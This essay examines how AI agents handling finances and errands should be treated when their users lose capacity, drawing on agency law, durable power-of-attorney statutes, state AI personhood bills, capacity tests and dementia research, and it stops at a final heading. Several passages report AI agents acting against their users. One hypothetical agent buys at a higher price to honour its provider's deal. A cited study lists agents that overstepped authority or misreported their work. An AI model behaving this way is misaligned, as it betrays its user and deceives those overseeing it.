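# AI Agents Acting for People Who Can No Longer Supervise or Revoke Them

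## Delegation, supervision and the ways they end

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person, such as paying a bill or phoning a clinic, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Because an agent works from instructions given earlier, it can keep working after the person has developed dementia, fallen into a coma, gone missing or been jailed abroad. Human helpers have always been able to do the same, with both good and bad results. Most of the terms for discussing AI agents come from the law of agency, which developed to deal with those human helpers.

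An agent is a person or system that acts for someone else, called the principal. The agent could be a solicitor, a son who does his mother's banking, or an AI assistant on a phone. An AI agent also has a provider, the company that builds or runs it, which has its own interests.

### What the principal's control does

The standard American definition of agency comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the law requires one person to act loyally and carefully for another. The relationship begins when one person agrees to let another represent him or her, and the other accepts both the task and the first person's control over how it is done. DeMott, a Duke University law professor who served as reporter for the 2006 summary, explained in *Defining agency and its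 scope* (2015) that a relationship missing any of these elements is not agency. One of her examples is *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 case in which the sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal as the state's agents. The US Supreme Court refused to let them because they "answer to no one" and chose their own arguments without anyone reviewing them.

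Authority is the agent's power to do things that bind the principal. Actual authority depends on what the agent, when acting, reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said or done. Some of this authority is implied, because principals don't spell out everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document sent by overnight mail but doesn't name a courier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the difference.

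Apparent authority is separate from actual authority and can outlast it. It rests on what an outsider, such as a bank, reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. A bank that has dealt with an agent for years and has heard of no change may keep following the agent's instructions after actual authority ends, and the principal may be bound by the resulting transactions.

Supervision is the principal's ability to see and judge what the agent does. An objection, here, is the principal's refusal of a single act, such as sending a letter or renewing a policy. Agents have a duty to follow lawful instructions, so an objection normally binds them. Revocation ends the agent's authority altogether. A principal may revoke even after promising not to, except under a few arrangements, such as a power that secures a debt. Revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of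 it.

This control makes it tolerable to give an agent vague instructions. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal, unlike some other fiduciaries, who are substitutes and decide for themselves what is best for the beneficiary. An agent must interpret its instructions in light of what the principal wants now, and the principal can send new ones whenever the agent misinterprets them. The duty of loyalty also depends on the principal. Without consent, an agent may not keep a commission from a seller or use the principal's property for its own ends. *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) explains that consent is valid only if it concerns a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction, and the agent has first disclosed every material fact the principal does not already know. Someone has to receive that disclosure, understand it and be free to refuse.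 A principal who can do none of this cannot release the agent from its duties and may never find out that it broke them.

The principal's attention matters even more when the agent is software. Riedl and Desai point out that a program does not agree to be under anyone's control and is not subject to the financial and criminal penalties that discipline human agents. An AI assistant is therefore an agent in practice, but probably not in law. They also describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. The user sees only that the purchase was within budget, so she sees no reason to complain.

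### What assistants do for older and ill people

Much of this delegation is already ordinary. In November 2026 Google made the task mode of its Gemini assistant free in six countries, and it can phone businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases, according to Steele's *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (2026). Voice assistants in Russia are gaining the ability to book doctors for older people, help them buy medicines and remind them to take them, though experts there worry about errors with drug names and doses (Белый, *Старости радость*, Izvestia, 2026). The technology chief of Guardian Life, a US insurer, has warned that AI agents are already calling insurers (Insurance Business, *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*, 2026). About one American adult in four cares for a loved one, and many of them are turning to AI, according to Spruill's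 *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (2026). Figures from AARP, an organisation for older people, show that use of generative AI among Americans aged 50 and over rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025 (cited in The News International, *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever*, 2026). That 30% includes people who only ask a chatbot questions, so the share who have given an assistant access to their savings must be smaller, though how much smaller is unclear. Medical decisions lag behind errands. Syed Mohiuddin, health lead at the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI can already help with administrative work but needs more complete records and stronger validation before it acts for patients (Deans, *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, 2026).

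Gemini can draw on a user's emails, passwords and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Users can set a hard spending cap, and they get receipts. If a user falls ill, the cap still applies, but the receipts are useful only if somebody reads them.

### Five ways to lose the principal

Seeing, judging, objecting and dismissing can fail separately. "Dismissing" here means revocation that actually reaches the agent.

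| Situation | Seeing | Judging | Objecting | Dismissing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | Mostly kept | Fades, unevenly | Kept, but a poor guide | Kept at first, then doubtful |
| Sudden incapacity | Lost | Usually lost | Lost | Lost |
| Full capacity, no contact | Lost | Kept | Lost | Lost in practice |
| Power to revoke, no way to notice a reason | Lost | Kept, with nothing to work on | Kept, unused | Kept, unused |
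| Death | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

In gradual decline, as with dementia, the principal may still receive and read statements but become less able to tell a sensible payment from a foolish one. This ability may fade for investments long before it does for groceries. The principal's objections also become less informative, since the same person might approve a fraudulent payment one day and try to dismiss the agent for paying the gas bill the next. The American Law Institute's rule handles this unevenness quite well, because losing capacity (the ability to understand, make and communicate a particular decision) ends the agent's authority only over the acts for which capacity has gone. The rule is poorly suited to slow decline, however, because the authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, and the decline may continue for years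 without a point at which anyone could give that notice.

A stroke, head injury or coma can end a principal's ability to supervise an agent within hours. The notice rule then causes a different problem, because everyone knows that something has happened but not whether the incapacity will last. A human agent's authority would ordinarily continue until the loss proves permanent or a court intervenes. This is sensible, since rent still falls due and the principal may be home in a week, but it means the agent keeps its full powers while the principal cannot check on it at all. Some strokes also take away speech but leave understanding largely intact. The patient can still make judgments but cannot express them, and people at the bedside may mistake this for a lack of understanding.

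An unreachable principal is someone who may have full mental capacity but whom nobody can contact, such as a hiker missing in the mountains or a journalist in a cell without a telephone. Being unreachable changes little legally, because the principal is still alive and capable and has not revoked the agent's authority. If a detainee tells her cellmate that she wants the assistant switched off, that does not revoke its authority, because the agent has had no notice. The authority does still end if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. The agent therefore has to judge for itself whether its instructions still apply, and it has less information to base that judgment on the longer the principal is out of contact.

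Another group of principals is healthy, reachable and free to dismiss the agent at any time, but has no way of noticing why they should. This group probably outnumbers all the others. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts about using AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected or wanted. They sorted the complaints into 23 kinds, including agents that overstepped their authority and agents that misreported what they had done. They then asked 73 experienced users about concrete scenarios. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, and users who had not yet encountered a given failure thought it less noticeable than users who had.

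A small group rated how noticeable a failure would be, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they notice it, and the posts came largely from programming forums. Still, there is reason to expect the pattern elsewhere, because the agent interprets the request, chooses the steps and then reports on how it went. An assistant that also answers the mail controls the channel through which an unpaid creditor would have complained. The law can make this worse for the principal. DeMott and Tan note that in dealings with outsiders, the principal is generally treated as knowing whatever the agent learned in the course of its duties. If courts applied that rule to an AI assistant, its user could be bound by a letter that only the assistant had read.

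Death permanently ends all four abilities. It also ends the agency, because the agent is an extension of a person who no longer exists. Here too the agent's authority ends only when the agent has notice, so an assistant that nobody tells may go on paying the dead person's subscriptions for months. Death is the easiest of the five in one respect, because an executor or administrator will normally take charge of the estate, with a clear right to see the records and stop the payments. A living person has no such successor unless that person or a court has arranged for one.

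### Ruth

Suppose a woman called Ruth is 82 and lives alone. Her AI assistant pays her bills, reorders her medicine and answers her mail, and it can move money out of her savings of $180,000. Her daughter, who lives in another city, helped set up the assistant and phones on Sundays. A neighbour has a key and does some of the shopping, and the assistant pays the neighbour back. The arrangement works well enough. But Ruth has mostly stopped reading the weekly summary of payments, so although she could dismiss the assistant at any time, she would not know whether she should.

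She has a stroke, and the neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor. In hospital she cannot speak, and the doctors will not yet say how much she understands or how much she will recover.

The assistant keeps working. It pays the electricity bill, as anyone would want, but it also reorders a blood-pressure drug that the hospital stopped on Wednesday. A roofer asks for a $6,000 deposit, and Ruth's earlier messages to him were friendly enough that they could be read as agreement. The neighbour asks for $900, which is more than usual, and says it is for things Ruth will need. Ruth's daughter asks for $20,000 for a rehabilitation clinic and, in a second message, asks for all payments to the neighbour to stop. The assistant has read and filed an email from the hospital, but no human at the provider has seen it, so it is unclear whether the assistant has "notice" of Ruth's condition in any sense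 a court would accept.

A week earlier, the assistant could have settled each of these quickly by asking Ruth. An agent must also obey people whom the principal has designated to give instructions, but Ruth never said whether her daughter or her neighbour was such a person. She may once have signed a durable power of attorney, which gives an agent authority that continues after the principal loses capacity, but the assistant has no record of one. Her bank sees valid credentials and a familiar pattern of payments. The provider could shut the assistant down, but then the electricity bill would go unpaid along with the roofer's. Ruth was the one person whose refusal would have settled any of this, and it is unclear who can refuse now.

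## Authority that continues after the principal loses capacity

For most of the history of agency law, a power of attorney signed by Ruth would have been useless by now. A power of attorney authorises an agent to act in the principal's place, but at common law, the law that judges built up case by case, it ended when the principal lost capacity. The American Law Institute's modern notice rule is less blunt. A chapter in a legal handbook, vLex's *Other Documents*, traces the old rule to the idea that agency depends on consent, and so ends when one side can no longer give it. On this view, the principal in effect consents again each day that she could dismiss the agent and doesn't. A woman in a coma can't dismiss the agent, so her silence doesn't count as consent.

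The reasoning is hard to fault, but the rule removed the agent just when the principal needed one. The remaining option was a guardian or conservator, whom a court appoints to decide for the person. Whitton (1996), in *Caring for the Incapacitated*, collected the usual complaints that guardianship is slow and expensive, that it takes away more freedom than it should, and that courts supervise it poorly. Wealthy people could avoid guardianship by putting their property into a trust. According to Dessin (1996), in *Acting as Agent Under a Financial Durable Power of Attorney*, estate-planning lawyers created the durable power partly for people who could not afford a trust.

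### How durability became the default

Virginia was the first state to let an agent's authority continue after the principal lost capacity. Its legislature allowed this in 1954 if the document expressly provided for it, according to Hook and Johnson (2009) in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*. They cite the statute itself, whereas the handbook dates the change to 1969. The idea entered the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for the states, in 1969, and a separate model law, the Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act, followed in 1979.

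The model acts on powers of attorney come from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers, judges and legislators, and have no legal force until a state enacts them. The comments in NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), which replaced the 1979 Act, describe the earlier act's aim as an inexpensive way to have someone manage property without going to court. The 1979 Act introduced a form of agency that could continue after the principal lost capacity, or begin at that point. It also upheld what an agent did in good faith after the principal died but before the agent learned of the death. But a power was durable only if the document said so. Otherwise the old rule applied, and the agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity.

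Section 104 of the 2006 Act reversed this by making a power of attorney durable unless it expressly provides that incapacity ends it. NCCUSL assumed that most principals want durability as a hedge against guardianship, but it had little direct evidence for this. The drafters had 371 survey replies, largely from lawyers, covering 44 jurisdictions, and durability by default is not among the eleven points on which they reported more than 70% agreement. Of the lawyers surveyed, 61% found that clients preferred powers that take effect at once, while 23% found that they preferred "springing" powers, which take effect only on a later event such as incapacity. These figures give NCCUSL's assumption some indirect support, since anyone who wants a power to take effect on incapacity also wants it to last through incapacity.

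Virginia once required express words for a power of attorney to continue after the principal lost capacity. It now makes powers of attorney durable by default too, under the Code of Virginia's *Power of attorney is durable*. Hook and Johnson still recommended including the express words.

Durable powers of attorney came with safeguards for the principal. NCCUSL set minimum duties for agents because, it said, the principal would often be unable to monitor them. An agent who accepts the appointment owes those duties, may have to account for the money, and can face a court challenge from people other than the principal. The document must expressly grant any power that could drain the estate or change the principal's plans for it. In return, banks and other outsiders generally have to honour the document and need not investigate the agent.

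The 2006 Act also changed who can dismiss the agent once the principal can't. Under the 1979 version, a guardian a court later appointed could revoke the power as the principal could have. The 2006 Act leaves that decision to the court, out of respect for the principal's choice, though the agent must answer to the guardian in the meantime.

### What ends the authority, and what does not

Under section 110, a power of attorney ends when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is accomplished (for example, the agent has sold the house that the document was about), or on an end date set in the document. It also ends if the agent dies, becomes incapacitated or resigns, unless the document provides for a replacement. If the agent is the principal's spouse, filing for divorce, annulment or legal separation ends it unless the document says otherwise. NCCUSL notes that a document might,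 since some couples divorce because one of them is catastrophically ill and needs public benefits. The principal's incapacity ends only powers that are not durable.

A durable power of attorney signed at 60 is still valid at 85 unless it contains an end date. People sign these documents long before they need them, so letting banks reject old ones as stale would hurt those who planned furthest ahead. The drawback is that the agent may become less trustworthy over those 25 years. A son who had a steady job when his mother signed may have since taken up gambling. She can revoke his authority while she has capacity. Once she loses capacity, she can't, and his authority doesn't lapse with time. Signing a new power also doesn't cancel an old one unless the new one expressly revokes it. A principal can therefore give one person broad authority and another a narrow task, such as closing a house sale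 in another state.

Authority can also end without anyone knowing it. Suppose a principal dies on Monday, and on Tuesday her agent, unaware of her death, sells her car. Under section 110(d), the sale binds her heirs because the agent acted without actual knowledge of the death and in good faith, which the Act defines as "honesty in fact". If the agent knew and the buyer did not, the sale still binds them through apparent authority. Without these rules, a careful buyer would have to check that the principal was still alive, and many would refuse to deal with agents. The estate bears the loss and has to pursue a dishonest agent to recover it.

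### Where an AI assistant stands

Section 102(1) defines an agent as a "person" with authority under a power of attorney. Section 102(6) lists what counts as a person, including an individual, a corporation, a trust, a partnership, a government agency and "any other legal or commercial entity". An AI assistant does not fit even that last category, because the law does not recognise it as an entity. Someone to whom an agent delegates authority must also be a person to count as an agent. Ruth therefore could not have named her assistant as her agent in a power of attorney. If her daughter held one, she could use the assistant but could not delegate her authority to it. California revised its standard form in June 2026, and the official digest in GovBuddy's *AB 2199* (2026) still refers to appointing "another person".

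The good-faith rule also fits software poorly, because a program is not honest or dishonest in the Act's sense. It is unclear whether a program can have actual knowledge of a death, just as it is unclear whether Ruth's assistant has notice of her stroke.

The provider, however, is a company, and a company is a person under the Act. The Act defines a power of attorney to include any electronic record that grants an agent authority to act in the principal's place, whether or not it uses the name, and an electronic process can serve as the signature. A set-up screen on which the user authorises a company to move money for her comes close to meeting that definition. If it qualified, section 104 would make it durable even if nobody had considered the question. The drafters almost certainly did not have this in mind in 2006, and a court might well answer that the user had switched on a program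 and had not appointed anyone. Still, a provider with carelessly written terms could take on more responsibility than it intended.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should not block AI agents without good reason. It treats an agent as a tool for exercising the user's own entitlement. A user who is entitled to visit a site may use whatever browser she likes, and the paper regards her AI agent as another way to visit. It also compares the agent to a surrogate, who makes decisions for a patient unable to make them, and argues that blocking the surrogate blocks the patient's own authority.

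Pattison and colleagues are concerned with access to websites, not incapacity, and the comparisons to a surrogate and to a browser have different implications once the user loses capacity. A surrogate starts work when the patient's judgement fails, but a browser at that point has no user. Pattison and colleagues also require the agent to stay within limits that would bind the user herself. If Ruth can't understand a roofing contract, she is in no position to agree to it, so under this requirement her agent can't agree to it for her.

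Standing instructions are easier to defend. When Ruth arranged for the electricity bill to pay itself every month, she made the decision then, and the software carries it out as a bank carries out a standing order. The payments need no new consent unless circumstances change a great deal. An instruction to look after the house is harder to defend because it leaves decisions for later, and Ruth can't make them after her stroke. Pattison and colleagues themselves distinguish AI agents from older bots by their ability to choose among options and weigh trade-offs, and an assistant becomes less like a browser as it does more of this.

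### The state bills

Several American states have tried to settle the status of AI by statute. Ohio House Bill 469 comes closest to Ruth's situation, at least in purpose. According to Fox News, its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, wants to stop AI from taking on a spouse's legal powers, such as holding a power of attorney or making someone's financial and medical decisions.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* does not mention powers of attorney. It would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood, bar them from marriage or any analogous status, and keep them from serving as company officers. Where the law requires an agent to be a person, an AI system could not be one, so Claggett would get part of what he wants indirectly. The bill would also refuse to recognise AI systems as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial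 accounts. That probably would not stop an assistant from paying bills out of its user's account, since the same section also covers assets that an AI system manages. It attributes them to whoever is responsible for the system's development, deployment or operation. Nobody can have intended it, but read literally, this might attribute Ruth's savings to her provider.

The bill has stalled. The House Technology and Innovation Committee heard it three times, most recently on 13 November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed no later hearing as of July 2026. Little time remains to pass it in the 2025–2026 session.

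Idaho, North Dakota and Utah went further, passing laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and a court challenge to Utah's is pending. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a short law that excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* closely follows Ohio's version. The Regulatory Review listed it as pending too, along with bills in South Carolina and Washington. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. By June its sponsor was talking about bringing back some of his AI ideas in new versions, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back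 on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), which suggests that the bill did not become law. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar proposal in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reported that much of the support for these measures comes from a fear that companies will blame their software for what it does. The fear is reasonable but has little to do with incapacity. Denying personhood keeps an AI from holding a power of attorney, but it doesn't settle what should happen to a program that is already paying someone's bills when that person loses capacity.

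### Should the assistant's authority survive?

The argument that it should runs like this:

1. People who hand over their affairs want the arrangement to last through illness.
2. If it lapses, they face guardianship or unpaid bills.
3. The user chose the assistant while she had capacity, and others should respect her choice.
4. So the assistant's authority should survive her incapacity.

The assumption that people want an agent's authority to continue after they lose capacity applies only partly to AI agents. People who sign a power of attorney often have illness in mind and choose someone they trust, while a person who connects an AI assistant to her bank account may only want to avoid typing in reference numbers. But NCCUSL observed that people also use powers of attorney for convenience while they are well, and the Act presumes that those are durable too, so a convenience motive alone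 doesn't defeat the assumption. Most users would presumably want the assistant to keep the heating on, but it is much less clear that they would want it to choose a care home.

People with a relative or friend they trust can name that person in a durable power of attorney, so they have an option besides guardianship or unpaid bills. For people with nobody to name, those two are closer to being the only options. Whitton cites a 1988 survey of older Americans living alone, in which 27% had no living child or sibling and 18% had nobody to depend on even for a few days. The figures are old, but the problem remains. Whitton proposed letting people appoint nonprofit organisations as their agents for both health care and money. Even without that change, payments set up in advance can continue without giving the assistant any power to decide on new ones.

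Respect for the user's choice also has a basis in the Act, where it is the reason a later guardian can't simply dismiss the agent. But Ruth chose to let the assistant move her savings when it could still ask her about anything unusual. A provider can also replace the model behind an assistant, so the software that acts for her in three years may have little in common with what she picked. The rule that authority doesn't lapse with time works tolerably for a daughter, because she remains the same person, but it makes less sense for a product that changes while keeping its name.

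The opposing argument starts from the conditions under which the user gave her consent:

1. She agreed on the understanding that she would stay in control.
2. Nobody has accepted a duty to act for her when she isn't.
3. If something goes wrong, there is nobody to sue.
4. So the assistant's authority should lapse when her capacity does.

The premise about control restates the old common-law rule, which every state has rejected as a general principle. People can consent in advance to a period without control, as they do when they sign a durable power of attorney. But either they need to know they are consenting, or a legislature has to make a considered guess about what they want, as it does where section 104 is law. No legislature has made that guess about software. This supports asking users during set-up what should happen if they fall ill, but it does not show that authority must lapse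 for someone who has answered the question.

A harder problem is that nobody has accepted a duty. Riedl and Desai point out that software does not agree to anything. The provider could agree, but it has other loyalties. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, as Riedl and Desai describe them, ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. That order is awkward for an agent who is supposed to put the principal first. Whitton draws on Henry Hansmann's economic argument about why nonprofit organisations exist. When customers can't judge what they receive, a profit-seeking firm can charge too much for poor service, and competition does not correct it. Hansmann called this contract failure, and nursing care for infirm people is a standard example. A for-profit assistant working for a woman who can't read her own statements fits the description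 well.

An AI agent's provider can be sued even though the agent can't, so the claim that there is nobody to sue goes too far. Riedl and Desai treat the liability of companies whose agents act disloyally as an open question, and the Ohio bill would allow claims against developers for defects. The bill would also make harm the responsibility of the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI", which might mean Ruth. In practice, the bigger difficulty is that remedies depend on someone complaining. Riedl and Desai note that a bank or card company can often reverse a purchase when the principal believes that the agent exceeded its authority, but a principal who has had a stroke is unlikely to report the purchase.

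The argument for lapse is stronger for anything that requires a new decision. Legislatures let authority outlast capacity on the assumption that a person would take on duties and answer for them, and no person has done so for an AI assistant. But the argument goes too far if it also stops an electricity payment that Ruth decided on herself. The most defensible position is that instructions the user fixed while she had capacity remain in force, but the assistant's power to make new decisions ends unless someone with durable authority takes charge of the assistant and answers for what it does.

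### Ruth, with and without a document

Suppose Ruth did sign a power of attorney over her finances fifteen years ago, naming her daughter. If it is durable, neither the stroke nor its age ends it. Setting up the assistant later did not revoke it either. Whether it is durable depends on the law of the state where she signed it, unless the document points to another state's law. If that state still followed the 1979 rule when she signed, the document must say that the daughter's authority continues after Ruth loses capacity.

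If the power of attorney includes them, the daughter can direct the assistant or switch it off, and a scanned copy is generally as good as the original for proving her authority to the provider. She can also refuse the roofer, stop the payments to the neighbour, whether or not she is right to, and pay the clinic from Ruth's savings if that is for Ruth's benefit. The 2006 Act excludes health-care decisions, so she would need separate authority to decide whether her mother takes the blood-pressure drug. If someone else has that authority, she would normally have to cooperate with them as financial agent.

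If there is no document, the electricity payment continues because Ruth settled it in advance. The neighbour's usual reimbursements arguably continue too, but $900 for things Ruth "will need" is a new request. The roofer has some friendly messages but no decision from Ruth, and the assistant should not treat the messages as a decision. The daughter's request for $20,000 also has to wait, even if the clinic is excellent and she is honest. She can pay for it herself for now or ask a court to make her Ruth's conservator, though Ruth may be able to talk again before the hearing.

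The drug reorder shows the limits of relying on earlier instructions. Ruth approved it when she had full capacity, but it has been wrong since Wednesday. Her authorization may still be valid, but the hospital's email is a good reason not to send the order. A strict rule that an agent's authority ends when its principal loses capacity would have stopped the order, but it would have stopped the electricity payment too. The rule would also have had to take effect on the day Ruth lost capacity, and her doctors can't yet say how much capacity she has lost.

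## Deciding that the principal can no longer supervise

Any rule about what happens when a principal loses capacity depends on somebody deciding that she has lost it. In Ruth's case, a hospital doctor can examine her and decide. But most people who lose the ability to supervise an AI assistant lose it gradually, without a sudden event like Ruth's stroke. They get worse at handling money, often over years, and the assistant may have more evidence of the decline than their doctor or children do.

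### One decision at a time

England and Wales have an unusually explicit test. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if she cannot make that decision at the time because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The law presumes that adults can decide for themselves, as Cardiff University's *Mental capacity* guide explains, so anyone who doubts it has to show that incapacity is more likely than not. A person is unable to decide if she cannot do any one of these four things:

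1. understand the relevant information, including the likely consequences of each choice and of not choosing
2. retain that information
3. use or weigh it in reaching a decision
4. communicate the decision by any means.

The details of the capacity test favour finding that the person has capacity. She can meet the understanding requirement with a simple explanation and pictures, and she needs to remember the information only for a short time. Even blinking can count as communication. If Ruth can squeeze a hand for yes and no, her lost speech doesn't show that she lacks capacity, and the question becomes whether she understands what the roofer is offering. She might have capacity to repay her neighbour for groceries but not to pay a clinic $20,000. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guide similarly contrasts simpler decisions with whether to move into a care home.

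The answer can also change from month to month. In *CogDrift-4D*, Vaish, Veeramalla and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 older adults talking to Amazon's Alexa every three months for 18 months, and gave each a standard 30-point cognitive test at every session. They classed scores of 18 to 25 as mild impairment and 26 or more as healthy. One 74-year-old scored 22 at the first session and 28 at the last, moving from the mild impairment range to the healthy range. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and a test score is not a finding about capacity. Still, anyone relying only on the first test would have had the wrong idea of this person's condition a year later.

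Another English rule is awkward for AI assistants, which have little except a person's behaviour to go on. Nobody may conclude that a person lacks capacity merely from their age, appearance or condition, or from behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. An unwise decision does not prove a lack of capacity either.

### Missing, detained or stuck abroad

The American power of attorney act of 2006 defines incapacity more broadly than the English test does. Section 102(5) covers people who can't manage their property or business affairs because they have an impaired ability to take in and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions, "even with the use of technological assistance". It also covers people who can't manage those affairs because they are missing, detained (which includes prison), or outside the United States and unable to return. A journalist of sound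 mind who is jailed abroad therefore counts as incapacitated under the Act, though she would have capacity under the English test.

The phrase about technology presumably referred to things like speech devices, and it is harder to apply to an AI assistant. A man who can follow his bank statement once the assistant has explained it in plain words is managing his money with assistance. If the assistant pays everything and he approves whatever it proposes, the assistant is managing it. The bills get paid on time in both cases, so an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

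Section 109 covers who may certify incapacity when a power of attorney takes effect only once the principal is incapacitated. The principal can name one or more people in the document to decide. If she named nobody, or the person she named can't or won't decide, a physician (or a licensed psychologist, where the state allows it) may certify an impairment in writing. If she is missing, detained or unable to return, a lawyer, a judge or an appropriate government official may do so. NCCUSL's examples of such officials are State Department officers and sworn police officers. This division makes sense because doctors have no special knowledge of whether someone is missing or detained. Anyone the principal named to judge her incapacity gets access to her medical information and may talk to her doctors, but gains no power over her treatment.

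An AI assistant cannot be the certifier, since it is not a person under the Act, but nothing in section 109 obviously prevents a user from naming its provider, perhaps by ticking a box during set-up. That would be a bad arrangement. The doctor's certificate is a fallback for cases where nobody has made a determination, so it could not be used to challenge the provider's. The user could revoke the power if she still had capacity, but her capacity would be in dispute.

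### Powers that wait for incapacity

A springing power typically takes effect only when the principal loses capacity. It is attractive because the agent cannot use her money while she is well, and 89% of the lawyers in NCCUSL's survey thought the law should allow such powers. NCCUSL still made powers take effect immediately by default, reasoning that an agent whom the principal would trust after she loses capacity should be trustworthy enough to hold the power now.

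The practical objection is that nothing takes effect until someone certifies the principal's incapacity. The geriatrician Leslie Kernisan, who has reviewed several such documents, reports in *How to Avoid Problems Due to Aging Incapacity* that some forms don't explain how to determine incapacity. Others require a statement from the principal's regular doctor, and many people don't have one. Most doctors have no training in judging long-term capacity, and she has known them to disagree about the same patient.

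Kernisan also describes an older woman whom a hospital evaluation had labelled with severe dementia. The woman's agent took over and moved her to a facility. Three months later, Kernisan found her doing much better than the label suggested, though she would probably still have struggled with her finances. Older patients often develop delirium in hospital, an acute confusion that can take months to clear. The woman was unhappy about the move. It is harder to decide how much a protest should count when the principal really has lost capacity. A principal who recovers can legally overrule her agent, but Kernisan says this can be hard to do without going to court.

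Kernisan would like documents to require evidence that the problem has persisted for at least three months or so. That would protect people with delirium, but it would leave someone like Ruth without an agent for three months. Giving a trusted person power that takes effect immediately avoids that gap. An AI assistant already has power, so its trigger would determine when it loses the power to make new decisions. That trigger is no easier to define.

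### Financial signs before a diagnosis

Doctors have long told families to look for signs of dementia in the chequebook, according to a profile of the health economist Lauren Nicholas (Whittaker, 2026, *Could Your Bank Account Reveal Dementia Before Diagnosis?*). The best-known evidence comes from a study by Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021), *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, which linked credit reports from 1999 to 2018 with records from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The study looked at people living alone, so that no spouse could take over the bills. Of the 81,364 people studied, 27,302 received a dementia diagnosis.

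Six years before a dementia diagnosis, 7.7% of people were at least 30 days late on a credit account, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. Subprime credit scores became more common two and a half years before diagnosis, at 8.5% compared with 8.1%. Just after diagnosis, the gap in late payments was one percentage point. The researchers found no such build-up before arthritis, glaucoma or a hip fracture, so poor health in general is an unlikely explanation.

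These estimates may be too low, because the researchers had to match the two sets of records on details such as birth month and census block. *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) matched about 2.4 million people by Social Security number and found effects two to three times as large before diagnosis. Having a spouse gave only partial protection. One year before diagnosis, the chance of a late payment was 1.5 percentage points above its baseline, a relative increase of 19.5%. That increase is serious across a population, but late payments are a poor guide to any one person's condition. The figures imply a rise from roughly 7.7% to 9.2%, so more than nine in ten people a year away from a diagnosis had no late account.

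In *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity*, Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared 16,742 customers of a large British bank whose agents had reported that they had lost financial capacity with 50,226 similar customers. Ten years before the agent registered with the bank, the first group was already spending more often on charity, insurance and household bills. Spending on travel fell eight years before registration, on hobbies seven years before and on self-care six years before. Contact with the bank dropped about four years before, and financial errors rose only in the last two years. Trendl and colleagues took the fall in online banking, together with lost cards and forgotten PINs, as a sign that these customers were gradually losing the ability to monitor their finances. Reports of fraud also jumped in the month of registration, which suggests that some families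 registered because of a fraud or discovered one when they first saw the account. The researchers relied on the agents' word to identify who had lost capacity, and some of the comparison customers may have been declining too.

An assistant would hide many of these signs. It pays the card bill whether or not the user remembers having a card, and the user no longer needs to log in. The Indicator from Planet Money's *Can Chinese AI solve inequality?* (2026) includes the story of Sanda Balaban, who visited her father after years out of touch. She found that he was spending thousands of dollars a month on dubious health products and online subscriptions, and that he hadn't paid income tax since 2014. An assistant would have renewed the subscriptions, and it might well have paid the tax too, leaving his daughter with one fewer sign that something was wrong.

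The remaining evidence is what the user asks for and how she asks. *PersonaDrift* (2025) lists early signs in language, such as a narrower vocabulary, more pronouns, repeated topics and lost coherence, but notes that few systems track language over time. The results so far are modest. Vaish and colleagues used the Alexa recordings to distinguish mild impairment from good health with 73% accuracy. In *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026), Gautam, Sargent and colleagues had language models judge chatbot interviews, and the best set-up was right for 74% of a test group of 31. Since 20 of the 31 reported no decline, answering "no decline" every time would have scored 65%. The models were predicting whether people believed they were declining, which is not a diagnosis, let alone a finding about capacity. *The WALLET Study*, which reviewed older people's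 current-account statements with them, warns against inferring from memory loss alone that someone lacks financial capacity.

### Timers that detect absence

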